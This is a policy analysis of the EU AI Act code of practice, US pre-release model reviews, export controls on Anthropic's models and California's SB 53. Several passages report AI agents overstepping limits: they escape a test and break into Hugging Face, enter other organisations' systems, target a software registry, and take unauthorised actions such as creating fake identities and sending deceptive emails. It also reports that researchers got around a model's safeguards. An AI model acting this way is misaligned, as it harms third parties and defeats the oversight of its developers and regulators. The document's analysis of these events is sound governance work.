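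## The EU code of practice: a voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU's code of practice is backed by a law, unlike the White House pledges and the Seoul company commitments. The AI Act of 2024 applies to developers whether or not they sign the code.

### What the Act requires and what the code adds

The Act binds every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, these companies must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free, open-source models are usually exempt from the first two duties.

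Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules.

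The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The code, which independent experts wrote after consulting nearly a thousand participants, fills that gap. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few with the most advanced models.

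A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a safety framework and assesses each model for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It decides whether the risks are acceptable using criteria it set in advance, and sends the AI Office a report on the model. If a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must send a first report within two days of learning of it. For some other harms, it has up to 15 days. But each signer chooses its own limits on risk, as at Seoul.

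| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission published the code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties began to apply to new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained the power to investigate, order changes and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

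Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the steps before a fine. The AI Office first requests documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

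Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission make some promises legally binding. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers during talks with the Commission to reduce a danger, the Commission can hold the developer to that offer and close the matter. The Commission has not announced any such decision.

### What a signature is worth

Lawyers disagree about whether signing the code creates a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. The French firm UGGC Avocats writes in *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication*, on Mondaq, that signers should benefit from a "presumption of compliance". The Act's text does not support this. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow developers to "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. They give a "presumption of conformity" only to developers that follow such a standard. Harmonised standards are technical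 standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

A signer can offer its adherence to the code as evidence that it complied with the Act, but the Commission may still find that it broke the Act, without first having to rebut a presumption of compliance. In practice, the Commission would find it awkward to punish a company that had followed the whole code, because it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate.

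Signing has other benefits. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on signing that it will focus its enforcement for signers on whether they adhere to the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the law, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its measures with the code's, so even companies that refuse the code can be measured against it. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. If the Commission fines a signer, Article 101 requires it to take the company's commitments under the code into account.

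The Commission acknowledged that signers might need time to implement the whole code, for example its security measures, and said it would initially treat those that had not yet done so as acting in good faith. A signer can withdraw at any time.

Signers can also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where they discuss how to apply the code. The taskforce cannot exempt members from the Act, because the Commission enforces the Act's rules on models. But membership gives signers a regular chance to influence how officials interpret the code, which may matter more to a large developer than reduced paperwork.

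The code's access incentive is therefore fairly small. Signing up to Safe Harbor let an American company receive European personal data, whereas signing the code only makes it easier for a company to show that it is meeting duties it already has.

### The companies that held back

In April 2026, the Commission listed 28 companies that had signed the whole code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many small firms that don't build frontier models. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

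Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers, went far beyond the Act and would hold back frontier AI in Europe. He had a point about scope. For example, the code commits signers to outside evaluation of their most advanced models, which Article 55 doesn't mention. But a code that only repeated the Act would give developers no guidance. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses the code has to work out for itself what else would satisfy the Commission. It may still prefer that to detailed promises that the Commission could quote against it.

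Meta did agree, in July 2026, to sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), writing for the company in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, says Meta had been putting the principle into practice since February 2024. If so, Meta was already largely following the labelling code before it agreed to sign, and its signature is a good example of the selection effect. In October Meta was also among ten developers that made commitments on personal data to Britain's privacy regulator, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*. It had been slower to let the American government examine its models. Officials were still urging it to do so in June, according to Moon (2026) in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*.

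Meta has published no gap analysis, and the Commission has announced no action against it under the rules on models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether refusing to sign the code has put Meta at a disadvantage.

xAI said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It remains bound by the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. In the month the Act's duties began, xAI finished the safety framework it had promised at Seoul, so the law may have played a part. Its later trouble with European regulators has mostly concerned matters outside the chapter it signed. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after sexually explicit manipulated images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins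 enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The British privacy regulator is investigating X and xAI too.

### Do signers disclose more?

Two transparency benchmarks allow a rough comparison of signers and non-signers. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), signers of the code, including xAI, scored on average 11.2 points out of 100 higher than non-signers. Most of the gap came from what companies disclosed about their models after release. The researchers doubted that the code had caused much of the gap, because the Commission published the code midway through their work and could not yet impose penalties. The gap is more likely a selection effect.

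*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) assessed 39 models for use in Germany's public administration. Signers of the code scored almost the same on transparency as non-signers, averaging 27.6 against 26.3, and the non-signers disclosed more about training data and computing power. Some non-signers release their models openly and have long described how they built them, so this result doesn't show that the code failed either.

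The summary of training content is a better test, because the Act requires one from every developer and the Commission has published a template for it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked for these summaries and found five to assess. The only one that failed was for Phi, a model from Microsoft, which had signed the code. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Swiss AI project published summaries that clearly met the standard, though neither was on the Commission's list of signers.

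OpenAI and Google had signed the whole code and xAI had rejected the relevant chapters, but as of March 2026 none of the three had published a summary. Models released before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, but that extension doesn't cover the new models these companies released after the duties began. Small teams had published summaries, so lack of resources is not a good explanation. The large developers had more to lose from disclosure, both to competitors and to copyright holders who might sue.

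A few signs suggest that the code affected what companies did. According to the index, Google's latest safety framework covered harmful manipulation, which the code lists as a systemic risk. Google may have planned to add it anyway, but the match is closer than a general promise to be careful would produce. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out how its practices fit the code at the end of July 2026. That was a year after the duties began and days before the Commission could impose fines, which suggests that the prospect of enforcement mattered at least as much as the signature.

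### Enforcement since August 2026

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine, corrective order or finding of a breach under the rules on general-purpose models. It had sent requests for information, which are a preliminary step.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision was "very cooperative" until August. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is probably the date of the announcement, since Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

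The Commission's requests came in two sets. In one, it asked developers of advanced models how they protect those models, whether they allow independent evaluation and how they monitor use after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, without naming them.

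The informal talks seem to have protected some companies from the second set of requests. This leniency rewards developers for talking to the regulator whether or not they have published what the law requires, but it may also be a sensible use of a small staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees.

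### Incidents that signers did and didn't report

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is some of the better evidence that the duties worked even before the Commission could fine companies. But the incidents were certain to attract attention, so the companies had a reason to warn regulators anyway.

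OpenAI was less forthcoming about an incident in May. Independent researchers revealed in September that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets the duty narrowly.

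Accounts conflict on a third case, in which thousands of agents used a German wiki as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson, when asked about the case, confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case. The spokesperson may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face.

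The Commission then asked the companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient.

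These incidents happened during testing, and it is unclear how far the Commission's powers extend to models at that stage. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who calls the Act "product legislation" built around the moment a product enters the market. The Commission replies that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

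If Gori's doubts are justified, the code still matters because its signers have promised to reassess risks after a serious incident, report the incident, and add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept these promises. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so wherever the Act doesn't apply, the code would be a pledge with no penalty for breaking it.

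The Commission has also had trouble examining models itself. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to its Mythos model. Both companies had signed the code. The EU eventually tested Mythos, but American export control orders meant this took months, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* It has published no findings. An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the most demanding duties still rely on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

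Companies may also doubt that the Commission will use its strongest powers against American developers. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement of the AI Act falls short of what he would like. But even a small chance of a fine can matter. If complying costs a company €30 million and the maximum fine is €3 billion, a 1 percent chance of that fine is enough to make compliance worthwhile.

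### Did negotiation add detail or weaken the duties?

Supporters can argue that the code got companies to accept detailed duties a year before anyone could enforce them, while critics can argue that industry used the drafting to weaken or delay those duties. The successive drafts partly support both arguments.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
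|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list of systemic risks | On a separate list of risks that signers could choose to consider | Signers must consider risks to fundamental rights, but the four risks they always have to assess don't include discrimination |
| Training data obtained from others | Signers check for copyright problems before making a contract | Signers seek adequate information about how others collected the data | No measure |
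| Outside testing of the most advanced models | Independent expert testing, with much of the detail left open | Required, with exceptions | Required, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the signer can't find a qualified tester |

The copyright chapter is the clearest case of dilution. The drafters reduced a duty to check third-party data to a duty to ask about it, then removed it. Developers also had a great deal of money at stake on copyright. The drafters may have decided that the Act didn't support the duty, but its removal still suited developers.

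The record on safety is more mixed. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby, had objected to compulsory outside assessment, but the requirement stayed in the code. Its exceptions could still weaken it considerably, because a developer decides how hard to look for a tester and few testers are qualified. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also applied pressure. They protested when the third draft made some risks optional, and the final text partly reversed that change. The final safety chapter has a narrower list of compulsory risks than the first draft but much more detail about how to address them.

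If the Commission accepts adherence to the code as sufficient, it is unlikely to enforce against signers any of the Act's requirements that the drafters left out. Critics' concern about dilution is therefore reasonable, even though the code can't change the Act and signing it creates no presumption of conformity.

The evidence that the negotiations delayed enforcement is weaker. The one-year gap between the duties and the fines was already in the Act when it became law in 2024, before the experts started drafting the code. The code was due by 2 May 2025 but came ten weeks late, which left developers 23 days before their duties began. The Commission's promise of good faith then gave signers more time in practice.

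In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including the rules on models. The Commission refused, and the rules on models kept their dates. It later proposed a simplification package, the AI Omnibus, which postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The rules for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* describes a shorter delay for some labelling duties, which existing systems had to meet by 2 December 2026.

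The Commission gave the lack of finished standards on how to comply as one reason for delaying the high-risk rules. The rules on models had the code, which may have helped keep them on schedule by making it harder for developers to argue that nobody knew what the law required. But European governments also had less reason to spare model developers, because the most demanding rules on models fall on a handful of mostly American companies, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses.

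## US pre-release reviews: voluntary in law, tied to release in practice

The EU has a law behind its code but had fined no developer under that law by early December 2026. The United States has no federal statute requiring developers to show models to the government before release, yet in June 2026 the government made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models and got OpenAI to limit a launch to about 20 companies.

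### What CAISI sees and what it publishes

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, described CAISI's access to models in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test a model before and after release. Developers often hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets the testers measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

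Outsiders see much less. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The testing body did publish reports on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model in late 2024, but outsiders can't count on it to publish others.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that are still unreleased. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples. The companies have described a few. In September 2025, for instance, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that it had fixed them within one business day. Such a fix takes little work and protects OpenAI's own customers, so the company would have wanted to make it even without a pledge. If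 a company delayed a profitable model because of a test result, that would be much stronger evidence that the agreements constrain companies, but NIST mentions no such case in its announcement.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump called off the signing of an earlier order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The unsigned draft had a review period of 90 days, IAPP reports. The order he signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the period to 30 days. It told officials to set up the following procedure within 60 days:

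1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for models' cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
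5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to let banks and power companies try a model on 1 October, it would give the model to the government no earlier than 1 September, and might not launch it publicly until November. Because 30 days is a maximum, two days of access would fit the text.

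The order's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at explaining how to grow a dangerous virus would not meet it.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection, because the clause applies only to that section and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a court could enforce, so a developer could not use it to stop an agency from restricting a model under a different law. The Commerce Department imposed such a restriction ten days after the signing.

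### The export controls on Anthropic

Most of the important decisions came before officials had finished the framework.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department put export controls on both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
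| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day |
| 8 July | Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, which the White House disputed |
| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3–4 August | The White House said the framework was complete and went through it with companies, but did not publish it |
| Early September | OpenAI said it had submitted its Astra model for review |

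Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic spent weeks testing those safeguards with the US government and others before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

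The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the NSA also lost access to Mythos.

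In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. He relied on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export law, and one export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use these models over the internet and the export rules don't control remote access.

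It is also unclear how much danger the bypass created. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models, several weaker ones found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and outsiders could test several of them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position.

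The controls may have had a political motive too. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. But two weeks after the controls, the administration also intervened in an OpenAI launch, so a grudge against Anthropic is less likely to be the whole explanation.

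Anthropic returned Fable 5 to the market after 19 days by changing the product and making promises. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the case for withdrawing the model was weaker than the order implied.

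Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and access to their safeguards. It said it would report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. It had already been doing some of this for nearly two years.

These promises created no new legal duty, but they differed from the White House pledges of 2023 because Anthropic could lose the right to sell its best models abroad if it broke them. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter listed commitments to deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could bring the controls back if Anthropic failed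 to meet them.

### The GPT-5.6 launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to restrict the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI complied on 26 June. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the participants in the limited preview with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had also approved each of them. The difference matters because OpenAI would still have chosen the participants itself if it had only informed the government about them.

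OpenAI's own framework didn't require this restriction. The company said GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, had not reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but didn't build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI cited uncertainty about the model's wider abilities as a reason for a phased release, so it may have wanted some caution anyway. But chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had been planning an "open access launch", and OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

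The limited preview lasted 13 days. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had then given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). They could have been substantial safeguards or changes to paperwork. Altman approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick" and expected the next review to go more smoothly.

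### An unpublished framework

An official told Axios on 3 August that the framework was complete by its deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day the administration went through it with a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that companies had been able to suggest changes to a draft, but nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final text, so participants have to rely largely on memory.

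Outsiders therefore know about the framework only from people who attended or heard about the meeting. It covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose risks to national security. A source told Nolan that the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials asked for models that are nearly ready to launch, not early versions. They would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Employees' access would be limited during the review, and Nolan takes "employees" to include the developer's own staff.

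That last rule could be the most demanding, because a company often uses its best model internally for months before selling it. A 30-day limit on internal use would slow the company's own research. It might also reduce the harm models can do before their release, which a pre-release review misses. Nolan reports that an unreleased model was partly responsible for July's break-in at Hugging Face. The framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

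The public accounts of the June reviews also mostly cover how people might misuse a model, with little about what a model might do unprompted. Britain's AI Security Institute later counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests in July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the versions on sale might not do the same. Still, the results show that both models could behave in ways that blocking dangerous requests from users may not prevent.

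Secrecy has some justification. If the exact threshold were public, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and an enemy could learn which abilities worry the NSA. But the executive order calls for only the benchmarking process to be classified. Officials could publish how long a review lasts, what happens if reviewers find a danger, and who decides, without revealing the tests.

### Releases since August

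Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, before the framework existed, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In early September, Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the review "productive", but he didn't say what it had found.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September and again limited the less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity. The company had promised in June to give officials early access to important new models, but the framework didn't require it to disclose whether it had done so for these.

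CBS News points out that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. A developer could therefore hold back a model for a month, or change it substantially, without outsiders knowing why. A lack of announced delays would not show that the reviews had no effect, or that they went well, because a developer could also skip a review without disclosing it.

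Compliance with the framework is harder to measure than compliance with the 2023 White House pledges, which researchers could score. The companies' promises may be more precise under the framework, but nobody outside the process can compare them with what the companies do.

### Open models and smaller firms

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also states that nothing in it restricts these models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Many of the best open models are Chinese. One source told Axios that American companies take part to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that".

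The voluntary US process excludes open models. It was never likely to bring in Alibaba or Moonshot, but it could have invited American developers of open models. Review before release arguably matters most for these developers, because mistakes in open models are the hardest to correct. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours and add a new classifier later, whereas a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

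There is also a practical reason to exclude open models. If American developers had to delay their open models and their Chinese competitors did not, users might switch to Chinese models, and the American developers would lose market share without any reduction in the danger. The same argument weakens the case for strict reviews of closed models. Nextgov reported in July that Chinese open models were beginning to show cyber abilities similar to those of leading American models. If so, holding back an American model for a few weeks does little to keep such abilities from attackers, although it can still give defenders time to fix flaws.

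Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and that some don't know whether they could submit a model. Semafor adds that firms may not opt in because nobody has told them what the framework contains. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

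These complaints are partly speculative. Forlini's sources said that various smaller companies attended the August meeting, and a firm outside the framework also avoids its delays. But early access does give companies a real advantage, since about 20 of them could use GPT-5.6 for nearly two weeks before their competitors. The public doesn't know how the government decides who is a trusted partner.

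### Is it a licence?

Critics on the left and right have both described this arrangement as de facto licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it, without authority from Congress. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was preparing a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

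Thierer and the Center for American Progress want different remedies. Thierer objects to the burden on companies as well as the secrecy. The Center accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. It is more worried about favouritism, and points out that under secret rules an administration could name its own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's.

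The administration answers that the reviews are voluntary and that its order rules out licensing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Supporters of voluntary rules argue that such rules can change as fast as the technology, while a licensing law would soon be out of date. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the September White House accord on these grounds. But Cato also complains that companies can't tell when, how or why the government may intervene.

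OpenAI welcomed the testing but not the restrictions on who could use its model. Anthropic promised to help write a voluntary standard, but it also wants "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer. It said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and that the order against Fable 5 did not follow such a process.

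Anthropic faced a literal licence requirement. The letter of 26 June said the company would no longer need "a license" to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The requirement formally covered only exports and foreign nationals, but in practice Americans lost access to the models too.

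OpenAI never received such an order, so the White House was right that OpenAI did not legally need its permission. But OpenAI had wanted an open launch, accepted a restricted one and launched fully only after officials had finished reviewing the model. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of those two weeks. Whether it fits the framework since August is less certain, because no developer is publicly known to have gone ahead against the government's wishes, and there is no public record of what happened to those that waited.

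### Promise or threat

OpenAI had planned an open launch, so the government's request probably changed its conduct, whereas no one can show such a change for most of the points on the White House scorecard. But OpenAI's agreement with CAISI did not require it to limit its customers, so compliance with that agreement can't explain the restricted launch.

The threat of controls is a better explanation. Suppose controls like those on Anthropic would harm a developer five times as much as two weeks of restricted access. The developer should accept the restriction if refusing would raise the chance of controls by more than 20 percentage points. Before 12 June, it might have estimated the increase at 5 points, since the department had never used the power on an AI model. After watching Anthropic, it might estimate 40. It would then accept a restriction it would have refused before, even though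 its agreements with the government hadn't changed.

The Center for American Progress makes the same argument without the numbers, calling the controls an implicit threat to every other developer. Axios reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. That restriction came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, which is consistent with the argument.

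However, the threat can't explain all the cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic had let the government test models since 2024, and OpenAI was already previewing GPT-5.6 when Anthropic received its order. Developers got useful information from those tests and gave up little in return. The formal models predicted this kind of cooperation as long as testing is a small burden. The summer's events show that developers will also accept a burdensome restriction if they think refusing would be worse for them.

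OpenAI had other reasons to please the government. It sells to the Defense Department, and it needed officials' goodwill while they were still designing the framework. Some of its caution may also have been genuine, and one launch isn't enough evidence to tell these motives apart.

Anthropic's experience could also give developers less reason to cooperate beyond the minimum, because cooperation didn't protect it from controls. The company had a testing agreement, let officials test its safeguards before the launch and, by one account, got their approval, but it still lost both models three days later. Anthropic responded by promising to do more, perhaps because it had no better way to get its models back. Short and Toffel's study of factories suggests that promises made under an explicit threat, as Anthropic's were, are less likely to last, and that close inspection helps them last. CAISI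 could provide that inspection by testing every major model, but outsiders can't tell whether it does unless the results are published.

The threat of export controls may not last. A court might agree with the experts who doubt that export law covers models that customers use remotely, or a later administration might promise not to use the law this way. If developers then kept submitting models and waiting for the results, that would be good evidence that the agreements had created a habit or a sense of duty. Going back to launching on their own schedule would mean they had complied mainly because of the controls.

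## Did voluntary AI commitments lead to law or delay it?

By early December 2026, California and New York had passed general laws on frontier models but Congress had not, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked it to. Both states copied much of what the companies had already promised, so their laws are the best evidence that voluntary commitments can become binding. The most plausible case of delay is the White House accord of September 2026, which the companies signed while several bills were before Congress.

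### California turns frameworks into duties

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that it would only require large AI companies to do the testing they had already promised. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

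Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the statute's opening findings, legislators credited major developers with voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, but concluded that some developers reported too little and that reporting had to be mandatory.

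| Earlier company promise | What SB 53 requires of large developers |
|---|---|
| Publish a frontier safety framework (Seoul) | Publish one and follow it |
| Set thresholds for severe risk (Seoul) | Explain how the company sets and checks its thresholds |
| Don't develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold (Seoul) | Nothing equivalent |
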